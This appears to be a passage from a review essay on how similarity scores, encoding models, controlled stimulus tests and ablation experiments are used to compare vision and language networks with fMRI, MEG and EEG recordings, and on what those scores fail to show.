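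Murphy and colleagues compared two vision networks with fMRI and MEG recordings of people looking at photographs. They shuffled the recordings so that each photograph was paired with the response to a different one, which should have destroyed any real match. The standard CKA score fell slightly for fMRI and not at all for MEG. A corrected version gave zero for shuffled and random data. With the right pairing, it showed a small match for fMRI and none for MEG. The correction was available in 2019, but uncorrected scores have continued to appear, and the formula that Han and colleagues give is uncorrected.

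Encoding models can also benefit from having many dimensions, even when tested properly on new stimuli. Elmoznino and Bonner (2024), in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, measured the effective dimensionality of network layers, roughly the number of independent directions in which a layer's responses vary substantially. A layer with hundreds of these directions is more likely than a layer with one to have some that happen to overlap with what the brain region represents, and the regression can use those to predict well. In their simulations, models with more dimensions could score higher for this reason alone.

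Elmoznino and Bonner then examined 568 layers of convolutional networks. Layers with higher effective dimensionality predicted monkeys' inferior temporal cortex better. The relationship held among layers at the same depth with the same number of units, and also when they used RSA without any fitting. It was weaker in most other visual areas and absent in the monkeys' V1. An earlier study of more varied architectures found no such relationship among trained networks. Elmoznino and Bonner reply that effective dimensionality isn't comparable across architectures and that the other study calculated it differently.

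They don't regard the relationship as a flaw in the scores. Layers with more dimensions were also better at learning new categories of object, so good vision may require a rich set of features. But if a layer scores well because its features are rich, the score is weak evidence that it performs any particular operation. They expect a layer with more dimensions to predict a brain region better even if the region has few dimensions.

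### Easy features outweigh hard ones

Most measures give more weight to features that make activity vary a lot, whether or not those features matter most to the system. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* works out how strong this effect is for CKA. If one replaces a single component of a dataset with noise of the same variance, the score between the original and the altered version depends on the squares of the variances λ:

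CKA ≈ Σᵢ≠ₖ λᵢ² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

Suppose a brain region's activity has two components, with variances of 9 and 1. Replacing the smaller one with noise still gives a CKA of 81/82, or about 0.99, with the original activity, even if that component encoded the animal's decision. Ridge regression has a milder form of the same bias. Its penalty shrinks the contribution of weakly varying features more than strongly varying ones, because a weakly varying feature needs a larger weight to have the same effect.

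The study also tested this on recordings from five experiments with monkeys. A program started with random numbers and gradually adjusted them until their similarity score with the recordings was almost 1. In one experiment, the monkeys had to attend to either the colour or the motion of moving dots. Numbers tuned to a near-perfect CKA score still carried less information than the recordings about which feature the monkey was supposed to attend to. Unregularised regression without held-out data had the same problem, and so did ridge regression on held-out conditions at some penalty strengths.

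This matters more because the important features don't always vary the most. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned to answer two yes-or-no questions about its input and answered both perfectly on new examples. A weighted sum of the inputs was enough to answer the easy question, while the hard one required a complicated nonlinear combination. A simple linear readout could recover both answers equally well from the last hidden layer, yet the easy answer accounted for more than 50% of the variance there and the hard one for about 5%.

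RSA was therefore misleading about what the network did. The network had mastered both questions, but RSA scored it as very similar to networks trained only on the easy question and very different from those trained only on the hard one. In another comparison, networks trained on several hard questions resembled each other less than they resembled networks trained on easy questions about the same inputs.

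Part of the explanation is that networks learn easy features first, and features learned early take up more of the variance. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. There are also several ways to compute a hard feature. To tell whether exactly one of two inputs is on, for example, a network can group the possible inputs in different ways, and each grouping produces a different pattern in the hidden layer. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), where these experiments first appeared, reports that the bias also influences which features a network relies on when it learns a further task.

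If brains have a similar bias, many networks could score well because they share the easy features that almost any training produces. Lampinen and colleagues suggest this as one reason such different architectures score so similarly.

The noise ceiling could also be misleading when researchers base it on how well one person's brain activity predicts another's. Two people may both compute a hard feature but represent it in patterns that no linear mapping can convert into each other. The ceiling then excludes that part of their activity as if it were noise, so a network can reach the ceiling without computing the feature.

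## Tests that change what the brain and the network are shown

In ordinary photographs and stories, many features occur together. Boats are usually on water and cars on roads, so a brain area that responds to an object's shape and a network unit that responds to its background will be active for the same photographs. More photographs of the same kind can't show which feature each system responds to. An experimenter can find out by choosing stimuli in which the features vary independently.

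### Separating features that occur together

Suppose a brain area responds to the shape of a boat and ignores the background. One network unit also detects that shape, and another detects water.

| Picture | Brain area | Shape detector | Water detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat on water | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Car on road | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Boat on road | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Car on water | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the experiment uses only the first two kinds of picture, both detectors predict the area perfectly. Testing on new photographs doesn't distinguish them, because the new boats are on water too. With all four kinds in equal numbers, the shape detector still has a correlation of 1 with the area, but the water detector's correlation drops to 0.

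The water detector can predict the area well even if the features don't always occur together. If boats and cars are equally common and the usual background appears in a share *p* of the pictures of each, the detector's correlation with the area is 2*p* − 1. When *p* is 90%, the correlation is 0.8, which is higher than many real encoding models achieve.

In the cleanest version of this experiment, researchers show the new pictures to both the animal and the network. In an easier version, they reuse existing brain recordings and change only the network's input. This can reveal which information in the network the predictions depend on, but it adds no new brain measurements.

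### Objects and backgrounds

*Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment* (Malhotra and Bowers, 2024) used the easier version on a Brain-Score benchmark of recordings from monkeys' inferior temporal cortex. The monkeys had seen 3,200 pictures of objects on backgrounds that the benchmark's designers had randomised so that scores would reflect object recognition.

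Some of the pictures showed the same object in the same standard pose on different backgrounds. Malhotra and Bowers fitted the usual regression, then tested it on 168 pairs of these pictures. The network received either the picture that the monkey had seen (the control condition) or the same object on another background (the swap condition). The swap cut the explained variance by more than half for all four networks tested.

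Malhotra and Bowers conclude that much of the score comes from the backgrounds, so the score isn't a good measure of how well a network models object recognition. That seems right. The drop in the score also suggests that the monkeys' neurons respond to backgrounds and that the networks share some of this information. If the neurons had ignored the backgrounds, it would have made no difference which random background the network received. The result therefore doesn't show that the networks and the monkeys respond to different things.

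Even a perfect copy of the monkey's cortex would score lower in the swap condition, possibly by about half. Suppose the object and the background contribute independently to a neuron's response, and the background accounts for 30% of the variance. The copy would respond to the wrong background, so its correlation with the neuron would be 0.7 instead of 1, and the explained variance would fall to 49%.

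The score that remains after the swap may reflect the object's texture rather than its shape, since the two pictures share both. Many networks rely on texture where people rely on shape. When researchers give a picture of a cat the skin of an elephant, people still call it a cat, but many networks call it an elephant. Malhotra and Bowers didn't vary texture, so their test can't separate its effect from that of shape.

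### New levels of a video game

Another way to change the stimuli is to fit an encoding model under one set of conditions and test it under another. Harel, Paugam and colleagues (2025), in *Brittle Brain Encoding*, scanned five people playing 22 levels of *Super Mario Bros.*, for 84 hours in total. They then fitted encoding models on recordings from 20 levels, using three sets of features:

- the activations of a small convolutional network that had learned to play those 20 levels
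- the activations of the same network with random weights
- the contents of the game console's memory, compressed to the same number of features

On new recordings from the same 20 levels, all three sets of features predicted brain activity fairly well, with an *R*² of about 0.3 in the best regions. The trained network did slightly better than the untrained one, which did slightly better than the console's memory. On the two remaining levels, all three did far worse, and for most players the drop was larger than any difference between the three.

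A console's memory is hardly a model of the brain, so its high score on familiar levels is a reason for caution about other high scores on those levels. Each player repeated the same levels many times, so the regression could use any features that identify a particular stretch of a level to learn what brain activity usually accompanies that stretch.

A follow-up, *Training neural networks from scratch in a videogame leads to brittle brain encoding* (2026), added a network that imitated the players and one based on an image classifier. According to its public peer reviews in eLife, the untrained network explained about 6% or 7% of the variance on familiar levels, and learning to play or imitate added only one or two percentage points. All the networks again did poorly on the held-out levels.

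The reviewers questioned the title's suggestion that training makes the predictions brittle, because the untrained network was just as brittle. One suggested that the regression had overfitted. Another was puzzled, since an untrained network has no more experience of the 20 familiar levels than of the other two, and suspected that those two were unusual. Overfitting to the familiar levels remains a good explanation. The second reviewer ruled out the regression because it had not been fitted on either set of test recordings, but it had been fitted on other recordings of the familiar levels. The other two levels may also be unusual, which is hard to rule out because there were only two.

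Poor prediction on the held-out levels shows that a good score on familiar levels can depend on a readout that works only for those levels. It doesn't show that people generalise better than networks, because the players had practised the held-out levels too. Those levels were left out only when training the networks and fitting the regression.

New images can cause similar problems for RSA, which usually involves no fitted readout. *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2021 study by Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam that compared many vision networks with fMRI recordings of people looking at familiar and unfamiliar objects. RSA scores for familiar objects were high only between the early layers and V1, and no layer had a high score for unfamiliar objects. The study did not find the match between the order of the layers and the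 order of the visual areas that Cao and Yamins's case for vision networks partly relies on.

### Changing the words and their order

In language studies, researchers can alter sentences to find out what a score depends on. Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity*, did this with GPT2-xl and the passage recordings from the confound analyses, in which ten participants read 627 intact sentences. They fitted the regression on GPT2-xl's activations for the intact sentences, then tested it by using the model's activations for altered sentences to predict the brain responses to the originals.

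| What GPT2-xl received in the test | Raw correlation |
|---|---|
| Original sentence | 0.35 |
| One pair of neighbouring words swapped | 0.32 |
| All words in reverse order | 0.27 |
| Content words only (nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs) | 0.28 |
| Nouns only | 0.21 |
| Function words only (such as "in", "to" and "that") | 0.06 |
| Paraphrase | 0.31 |
| Another sentence from the same passage | 0.31 |
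| Another sentence on the same topic | 0.11 |
| Random sentence | 0.01 |

Reversing the word order of a sentence destroys most of its grammar, but the score kept about three quarters of its value. Removing the content words eliminated nearly all of the score. Kauf and colleagues conclude that the score depends mainly on word meanings rather than grammar. They found the same pattern when they also fitted the regression on altered sentences, so it isn't merely a result of fitting the regression only on unaltered ones.

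However, Kauf and colleagues used the kind of shuffled split that Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues later criticised. Unlike function words, content words identify a sentence's passage in any order, so the leak alone could produce much of the pattern in the table. It would also help explain why a sentence from the same passage did so much better than one on the same topic.

The figure for sentences from the same passage also includes sentences that weren't exchanged, about 54% of the total. Kauf and colleagues could exchange sentences only within the test set, which often contained just one sentence from a passage. A version with larger test sets reduced the unexchanged share to 17% and gave the same overall pattern.

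The main conclusion probably holds, because the analyses that held out whole passages also support it. In those analyses, static word vectors, sentence position and sentence length, none of which encode word order, together accounted for most of what GPT2-xl explained.

But this conclusion applies only to the score. The participants read only intact sentences, so their brains may have responded to grammar in ways that the regression missed. Kauf and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people read scrambled sentences themselves. Their language network responded as strongly to these as to intact sentences, provided that words which belong together stayed close to each other. GPT2-xl's score was almost the same whether or not they did, with a correlation of 0.29 after several swaps that kept related words close and 0.30 after a rearrangement that separated them. The earlier experiment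 measured the strength of a response, while the score measures the accuracy of a prediction, but the comparison suggests that the score can miss something that affects the brain.

Most of GPT2-xl's score doesn't require grammatical input, so a high score for a layer is poor evidence that the score came from attention heads like the one in BERT that links verbs to their objects.

### Stimuli that only a network treats as equivalent

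Two systems that respond to the same things must also ignore the same differences. To recognise a chair, a person or a network has to ignore changes in lighting and viewing angle. But a network may also ignore differences that matter a great deal to people, and natural photographs seldom reveal this.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, looked for such differences without having to guess in advance what they were. The method starts with a natural image *x* and an image of random noise *x*′. A program then adjusts the noise step by step to minimise

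‖*f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*)‖ / ‖*f*(*x*)‖

where *f* gives the activations of one layer. When the activations are almost the same, *x*′ is a model metamer of *x*. Every later layer receives nearly the same input for both images, so the network also puts them in the same category.

People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. They could recognise those made from early layers, which looked much like the original images. For ten standard vision networks, recognition fell towards chance at the latest layers, where many metamers looked like noise. Results were similar for spoken-word metamers made from two hearing networks.

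Networks trained without category labels and networks trained to rely less on texture had the same problem. Training networks to resist small misleading changes to their input made their metamers easier to recognise, but not as easy as natural images. Other networks also tended to fail on the metamers that people couldn't recognise. Much of what a network ignores therefore seems to be specific to that network and not something it must ignore to recognise objects.

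If two images produce the same activations, an encoding model that predicts brain responses from those activations must predict the same response to both. It would predict the same response to a photograph of a chair and to its late-layer metamer, even if the metamer looks like noise. In a brain area that people use to recognise objects, the real responses presumably differ. Scanning people while they look at metamers would test this. If the responses do differ, the encoding model would fail the test, however well it predicts responses to photographs.

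Ordinary brain scores are poor predictors of the problem. Feather and colleagues compared 26 vision networks and found no significant correlation, after correcting for multiple tests, between a network's score on Brain-Score's neural benchmarks and how recognisable its metamers were. The networks they tested first included those then ranked first, second and fourth on such a benchmark. For 17 hearing networks, the correlation between metamer recognisability and explained variance across auditory cortex was −0.06.

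Passing the metamer test means little on its own. A system that copied its input unchanged would pass, because its only metamers would be near-copies of the original. Failing the test shows only that the network's features aren't enough to explain how people recognise things; the brain may still have those features. The test also compares a network's layer with a person's judgement, not with a particular brain area. People may have peculiar metamers of their own, which nobody can generate without access to all the activity in a brain. Feather and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the gap between networks and people, since changes to a network's training or architecture can remove many of its peculiarities.

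### Should controlled experiments outrank benchmarks?

Bowers and colleagues argue that researchers should judge vision networks mainly by controlled experiments, in which the experimenter varies one property of the stimuli to test a hypothesis. They object that confounds can produce high benchmark scores, as the mimic effect does for RSA. They also think benchmarks teach us little even when the scores are accurate. A network that falls short of the noise ceiling might need different images, a different architecture or a different task, and the size of the gap doesn't indicate which. But if a network calls the cat with elephant skin an elephant, researchers know what to fix.

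Averaging scores across conditions can hide a network's failure on one type of image. One of Brain-Score's behavioural benchmarks came from an experiment that compared photographs with line drawings and other altered images, but the platform combined all the conditions into one number. A network that scored 0.6 on photographs and 0 on drawings would have the same average across the two as a network that scored 0.3 on both.

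Bowers and colleagues also object that benchmarks exclude theories that can't take a photograph as input, including some that explain many results from psychology. They claim that current networks explain almost none of these results.

Golan and colleagues accept that networks fail to explain many psychological findings, but they call the choice between benchmarks and controlled experiments a false dichotomy. Both test a model's predictions. Controlled experiments answer specific questions, but the experimenter's theory determines those questions, and the experiments may miss what makes vision hard under realistic conditions. Benchmarks cover far more of what people see, though Golan and colleagues concede that they "risk inconclusive results" because they aren't designed to decide between mechanisms.

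I think their best argument is that networks make severe tests possible. Because a network makes a prediction for any image, researchers can search for the images on which it is most likely to fail. Metamers are one example. Another is "controversial stimuli", images that two networks classify differently, which people can then judge. A verbal theory of object recognition doesn't allow this kind of search.

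DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues (2023), in *Let's move forward*, put more weight on shared benchmarks. They argue that hand-made stimuli cover almost none of the space of possible images, and that explaining each laboratory effect separately will never produce a theory of vision. They also say that any behavioural finding can become a benchmark. They had already converted one experiment on shape perception, and some networks came within the noise ceiling of the human data.

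In their reply, *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues deny that they want to abandon neural networks. They agree that both kinds of study test predictions, but say that only controlled experiments can rule out confounds and so explain why a prediction succeeded. They point out that controlled experiments revealed both of the network flaws that Golan and colleagues cite as having driven progress: reliance on texture and sensitivity to tiny changes in pixels. They welcome controlled experiments on Brain-Score, provided that it measures whether a network reproduces the effect of the property the experimenter varied. They are building a collection of such tests, called MindSet.

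Bowers and colleagues have the better case on the narrow question of what a high score on natural stimuli reveals about a network, and Golan and colleagues' concession supports it. But a controlled experiment rules out only the confounds that the experimenter thought of. Malhotra and Bowers, for example, varied the background but not the texture. By contrast, the search for metamers, which needs the kind of model that Golan and colleagues defend, revealed differences that no one had specified beforehand.

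### What an attention head responds to

The same approach could test whether word position explains the grammatical correspondences that Kumar and colleagues found between attention heads and brain regions, such as the one for direct objects. The following two sentences contain the same words:

- The rebels hatched the plan while the guards were asleep.
- While the guards were asleep, the rebels hatched the plan.

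The word "plan" comes fifth in the first sentence and tenth in the second. Researchers could fit an encoding model on ordinary stories, then test it on many such pairs, preferably recording with electrodes because fMRI is too slow to separate the words easily. If the region responds to the link between verb and object, its response should come earlier in the first sentence. If it only tracks the position of words, the timing should be the same in both.

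If the readout worked for other sentences of this kind, a mismatch would be strong evidence that the head and the region don't respond to the same things, which is the first condition for a functional analogy. A match would rule out word position as the explanation, but not others, such as how predictable the object is. Further pairs could vary those factors too, and each match would make it more likely that the head and the region respond to the same relation.

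Even then, the head and the brain region could combine the verb and the object in different ways, or the rest of BERT could not use the head's output, just as it doesn't use the output of the disconnected copy of a head.

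## Removing or altering brain-aligned components

In an ablation experiment, researchers remove a component from a network, usually by setting its output to zero, and measure how much worse the network then does at some task. This can distinguish an attention head in BERT from a disconnected copy of it, which similarity scores can't do. Removing the original might make BERT worse at guessing words, but removing the copy would change nothing.

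Kumar and colleagues compared BERT's heads with brain recordings but didn't remove any. *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026) ranked the heads of 17 language models by their resemblance to brain activity during a task, then removed heads in that order and tested the models on the same task.

### A puzzle for people and language models

The brain recordings come from an earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition* (2025). The team recorded EEG and tracked eye movements while 25 adults each worked through up to 400 puzzles. In each puzzle, participants saw seven icons in a row and chose the missing eighth from four options. The icons followed one of eight abstract patterns. For example, the answer to AAABAAA is B.

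Each time a participant's gaze settled on part of the sequence, the researchers kept the next 600 milliseconds of EEG. They averaged these stretches over 17 electrodes at the front of the head, then over trials and participants, to get one waveform for each pattern. The human RDM contains the dissimilarity between the two waveforms in each of the 28 pairs of patterns.

The models received words instead of icons. For AAABAAA, a prompt might contain "lamp lamp lamp river lamp lamp lamp", and the correct next word would be "river". Each prompt began with three solved examples of the same pattern. The models had between 3 billion and 72 billion parameters, and their accuracy on the multiple-choice version ranged from 25% to 87.5%. Llama-3.1-70B, which Pinier and colleagues studied most closely, got about 71% right. It has 5,120 attention heads.

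Every head received three scores. The brain score is an RSA score, calculated as the rank correlation between the head's RDM for the eight patterns and the human RDM.

The patching score estimates how much the head contributes to the right answer. The researchers scrambled part of each prompt so that it no longer contained the pattern, which made the model unlikely to answer correctly. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts and measured how far the probability *p* of the correct answer rose. Doing this for every head is slow, so for most models they used an approximation based on how steeply *p* changes with the head's output **z**:

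change in *p* ≈ (**z̄**_intact − **z**_scrambled) · ∂*p*/∂**z**

Heads with high patching scores are called function-vector heads. The term comes from Eric Todd and colleagues (2024), who found that the outputs of a few heads can carry the task a model has inferred from its examples.

The concept score measures whether a head represents the abstract pattern. It is high if the head's output is similar for any two prompts with the same pattern, even when one uses English words and the other German words or symbols, or when one is multiple-choice and the other open-ended. In earlier work on verbal analogies, Opiełka and colleagues found that the heads with the most consistent representations across formats are not the ones that contribute most to the answer. They call these consistent representations concept vectors.

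### Resemblance and causal effect

Brain scores were almost unrelated to patching scores. The rank correlation across heads averaged 0.017 over the 17 models and never exceeded 0.077. Brain scores correlated somewhat more with concept scores, averaging 0.10 but ranging from −0.20 to 0.33. This correlation was positive in every Llama model and every base Qwen model, and negative in the instruction-tuned Qwen models.

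The figure of 0.017 slightly exaggerates the separation, because most heads barely affect the answer and their order is largely arbitrary. In Llama-3.1-70B, the approximate and full versions of the patching score agreed closely on which heads had large effects, but their rank correlation was only 0.60. Removing the heads is a better test than comparing their rankings.

Pinier and colleagues removed heads cumulatively, starting with the highest-ranked, and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing the same number of randomly chosen heads. The extra losses, averaged over the 17 models, peaked as follows.

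| Heads removed in order of | Largest loss beyond random removal | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Patching score | 42.6 percentage points | 12.5% |
| Concept score | 20.7 percentage points | 19.5% |
| Brain score | 12.8 percentage points | 24.5% |

In Llama-3.1-70B, removing the 125 heads with the highest patching scores, about 2.4% of the total, reduced accuracy from 71.5% to below the 25% expected from guessing. Removing heads chosen by brain score reduced this model's accuracy about as much as removing random heads.

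The patching score's win is unsurprising because it ranks heads by their estimated effect on this task. The comparison with random heads is more informative about the brain score, and it doesn't support the view that brain-like heads contribute nothing to the task. Over the first 30% of heads removed, removing heads in order of brain score did more damage than removing random heads in 15 of the 17 models. However, the random heads didn't come from the same layers as the brain-like ones. If brain-like heads are more common in layers where any removal is harmful, some of the 12.8 points is due to their location rather than their resemblance to the brain.

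### Heads that look where people look

To find out what the brain-like heads do, Pinier and colleagues examined what the 20 highest-scoring heads in Llama-3.1-70B attended to. Seven, which they call repetition heads, attended more to repeated symbols, such as the second A in AAABAAA. Nine, which they call novelty heads, attended more to the symbol that occurs only once, such as the B. The researchers found a profile like that of the novelty heads among the most brain-like heads of all 17 models.

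Novelty heads also resemble people more directly, in where they attend. For each pattern, the researchers compared how long participants looked at each position with how much attention the heads gave it. They first subtracted each position's average, so that a general preference for, say, the end of the row wouldn't count. The novelty heads' attention correlated positively with gaze in every model, at 0.37 on average, while the repetition heads' attention correlated negatively, at −0.29.

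Removing heads in order of their similarity to the novelty profile did no more harm than removing random heads, and usually did less. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing 800 heads in this order left accuracy at 63.5%, while removing 800 random heads brought it below 50%. Novelty heads also mattered little on eight other tests, including retrieving a fact from a long text and working out what a pronoun refers to. Removing repetition heads did more harm, lowering scores by up to 11.2 points more than random removal did.

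Where a head attends doesn't show whether the model uses the information there. In five of the eight patterns, the symbol that occurs once is also the answer, and both novelty heads and function-vector heads attend to it. Someone who saw only a novelty head's attention would therefore probably conclude that the head helps the model solve the puzzle. The match with human gaze was concentrated in these five patterns, which can't show whether people looked at the symbol because it was the odd one out or because they had worked out that it was the answer.

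Novelty heads attend where people look and matter little, but the EEG comparison did not single them out, which makes the case against them less clear. On average, 44% of each model's 20 most brain-like heads matched the novelty profile, compared with 47% of all heads.

The other result comes from an additional test on Llama-3.1-70B, in which the researchers removed 130 repetition heads from its middle layers and, separately, 130 novelty heads from roughly the same layers. Removing the novelty heads lowered accuracy by 15 points, while removing the repetition heads lowered it by only 5.5. This reverses the main result. Novelty heads in the middle layers seem to do something useful, and the heads that best match the novelty profile may be in layers where removal does little harm. Without a comparison that removes 130 random heads from the same layers, it is hard to know how much of the 15-point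 drop is due to the novelty profile.

### What the EEG comparison could have missed

The brain score depends on a single EEG signal with 28 values. Rank correlations between unrelated lists of 28 numbers vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.19, so some of the 5,120 heads will resemble the human RDM by chance. The 28 values also aren't independent, since each pattern contributes to seven of them. To the extent that chance determines the ranking, removing heads in that order is like removing random heads, and will do little damage even if truly brain-like heads are essential. A more reliable target could therefore produce a stronger link between brain scores and damage.

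Different recordings might also pick out different heads. Participants inspected the icons at their own pace, and Pinier and colleagues acknowledge that the frontal signal can reflect looking, attention and difficulty as well as reasoning. They conclude that brain alignment mostly captures how a model reads the sequence and only faintly how it solves the puzzle. No one knows whether people need this frontal activity to find the answer. If they don't, a head could be a counterpart of whatever produces the signal, and the model could still solve the puzzle without it.

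Ablation can also miss components that matter. Suppose two heads both copy the symbol B to the end of the prompt, and either is enough for the right answer. Removing only one changes nothing, so a researcher who tested each head separately would conclude that neither has a role. Removing hundreds of heads together reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, because a backup head may rank too low to be included. A small drop in performance therefore shows that the network can do without a head, but not whether it normally uses that head.

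### Training a network to predict brains badly

Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, reached a much more positive conclusion about brain alignment. They retrained whole networks, without removing any components, so that the networks predicted brain activity less well, and then tested what else had become worse.

Merlin and Toneva used small versions of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama, and fMRI recordings of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* and six people reading stories from a podcast. During retraining, each network had two outputs. One predicted words, as usual, and the other predicted the fMRI recording from the network's vectors. They call the second output the brain mapping head, which is unrelated to attention heads.

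In ordinary training, both the brain mapping head and the network beneath it would change in whatever direction improves the prediction. Merlin and Toneva inserted a gradient reversal layer between them, which flips the sign of the correction on its way down. The brain mapping head keeps trying to predict the recording, while the network changes so as to make this harder. In simplified form, each training step changes the network's weights θ by

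Δθ = −η (0.1 × ∂*L*_words/∂θ − 10 × ∂*L*_brain/∂θ)

where η sets the size of the step, *L*_words is the error in predicting words, and *L*_brain is the error in predicting the brain. Without the reversal, the second minus sign would be a plus. *L*_brain is the negative of the squared correlation between predicted and actual activity. Because of the squaring, the network can't escape by making the predictions consistently wrong, which would leave just as much information about the brain in its vectors.

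This kind of retraining could damage a network regardless of what the recordings contain. Merlin and Toneva therefore trained control networks in the same way, but shuffled the order of the brain images. The shuffled images no longer corresponded to the text, so the control networks had nothing systematic to unlearn. Merlin and Toneva compared a misaligned network with its control only if the misaligned one predicted the brain significantly worse and the two didn't differ significantly at predicting words. For BERT and the *Harry Potter* recordings, six of the eight participants met this condition.

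They then used over 200 datasets to test what each network represents about language, from parts of speech to negation and the structure of an argument. Overall, the control networks did significantly better than the misaligned ones. The difference was clear for BERT and Llama. For GPT-2 it narrowly missed significance with the *Harry Potter* recordings (p = 0.055), and the results with the podcast stories were inconsistent, perhaps because the retraining had reduced brain alignment less. The summary measure counts the share of tests on which one network significantly beat the other, so it doesn't show how large the deficits were.

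Merlin and Toneva conclude that brain alignment is necessary for linguistic competence, but a simpler explanation is that the retraining removed general information about language. Activity in the language regions depends on what a person is reading, so a network's information about words and grammar helps to predict it. If these regions respond differently to nouns and verbs, for example, retraining can make their activity harder to predict by blurring that distinction in the network's vectors. The network will then do worse on a test of parts of speech. This would happen whether or not any part of the network processes nouns and verbs the way the brain does.

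The shuffled images don't rule this out. The text can't predict them, so the control networks could predict them poorly without losing linguistic information. A stricter control would train a network to predict something else that depends on the same text poorly, such as the activations of an unrelated language model, until it had lost a comparable amount of linguistic information. If the brain-misaligned network still did worse, the difference would have to come from the kind of information it lost rather than the amount.

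The choice of tests makes the simpler explanation more plausible. For each dataset, the researchers trained a classifier to read a linguistic property from the network's vectors. An encoding model also reads information from those vectors, so making them less informative is likely to lower both scores. The properties include sentence length and which words a sentence contains, both of which can contribute to brain scores without any shared processing. The tests also don't show that the network has become worse at using language. It could still predict words about as well as before, perhaps because it had kept some of the information in a form that the classifiers couldn't read.

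### Training on brain recordings

Merlin and Toneva also ran the opposite experiment. They removed the reversal layer so that the same procedure trained networks to predict brain activity better, which researchers call brain-tuning. The brain-tuned networks did better than the shuffled-image controls in every setting, and better than the original networks, before any retraining, in most settings.

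Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024), in *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-Tuning*, had earlier applied the method to three models that take recorded speech as input. Such models tend to predict activity in the brain's language regions from the sounds of speech more than from its meaning. The researchers tuned each model on fMRI recordings of people listening to 6.4 hours of stories. Two of the three models then predicted activity in these regions about 30% better on a story left out of the training. In all three, the predictions came to depend less on simple properties of the sound. The models also improved on most other tests, including word recognition, but not consistently on emotion recognition.

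This study has a control closer to the one missing from the misalignment experiment. Moussa and colleagues tuned copies of the models to predict the activations of a much larger speech model for the same stories. These copies generally improved less than the brain-tuned ones, so the brain recordings contributed something that this substitute didn't. Other copies, tuned to predict the activations of text-based language models, improved on two tests, the same two on which brain-tuning helped most. Brain recordings probably help partly because they contain information about meaning, which a text model can also supply.

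Brain-tuning shows that brain recordings can be useful training data, but it makes a high brain score harder to interpret. The early results on vision were interesting partly because nobody had trained the networks to predict neural responses. A brain-tuned network has been trained to predict brain recordings, so a high score is no longer a sign that the network and the brain arrived at the same solution independently. The score can still show whether the network generalises to new people and stories.

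### Finding units with a neuroscientist's localiser

A third approach selects units by how they respond to different kinds of text. Neuroscientists find a person's language network with a localiser, a short experiment that identifies the voxels that respond more strongly to sentences than to invented words. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) applied the same test to language models, using 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words. In each model, they selected the units that most reliably responded more strongly to the sentences. A unit is one number in the running vector at the output of a layer, so a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector has 131,072 units.

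They then set these units to zero in ten models and compared the damage with that from zeroing the same number of randomly chosen units. The figures below are averages over three collections of language tests.

| Model | Intact | Top 0.125% of language units removed | Random 0.125% removed | Top 1% of language units removed | Random 1% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 71.0 | 68.9 | 70.6 | 58.0 | 68.8 |
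| LLaMA-2-7B | 72.4 | 51.6 | 72.5 | 40.4 | 70.9 |
| Gemma-2B | 69.7 | 45.4 | 69.5 | 38.2 | 60.2 |

One model continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating the word "fool" after its top 1% of language units were removed. It completed the sentence normally when random units were removed instead.

The language units also resembled the brain's language network. They responded most strongly to sentences and much less to arithmetic or computer code. As inputs to an encoding model, they predicted brain activity better than random units did, but only in small sets. The advantage was significant for sets of up to 0.25% of a model's units with isolated sentences, and up to 0.0625% with passages. It was not significant on either dataset at 1%, the size that did the most damage when removed. Information about language is probably spread so widely through a model that any large set of units contains enough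 of it to predict brain activity.

This is still the best evidence that some units are both brain-like and important, but AlKhamissi and colleagues selected the units for their response to sentences, not for their brain scores. A unit that carries a lot of information about sentences will help a model process them and will also help predict brain activity in someone reading them. It can therefore be both brain-like and important without either property depending on the other. The study also didn't match the random units to the selected ones for activation size. Some units in transformers have far larger activations than the rest, and setting these to zero can severely impair a model whatever they represent.

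Localisers have been less successful for other faculties. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, tested two localisers on 16 models. One was meant to find units involved in theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people believe, by comparing stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. The other compared hard sums with easy ones. For both localisers, removing the 1% of units that responded most selectively did not do significantly more damage than removing random units. On one mathematics test, removing the units that responded least did the most damage. Removing units found by the arithmetic localiser also harmed theory-of-mind performance more than removing units found by the theory-of-mind localiser.

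The ablations do not support calling these units "theory-of-mind units", even though researchers find them with the same localiser that identifies the theory-of-mind network in people. One possible reason is that the localiser's ten stories of each kind are too few to isolate the right units among so many.

### Why the studies disagree

The three main studies don't contradict each other, because they selected, altered and measured different things.

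| Study | Basis for selection | Intervention | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinier and colleagues | Similarity of each attention head to an EEG signal from the same task | Removing the heads | Accuracy on that task |
| Merlin and Toneva | None; the whole network changed | Retraining to make fMRI recordings harder to predict | Linguistic properties that classifiers can read from the network |
| AlKhamissi and colleagues | Preference of each unit for sentences over non-words | Removing the units | Scores on language tests |

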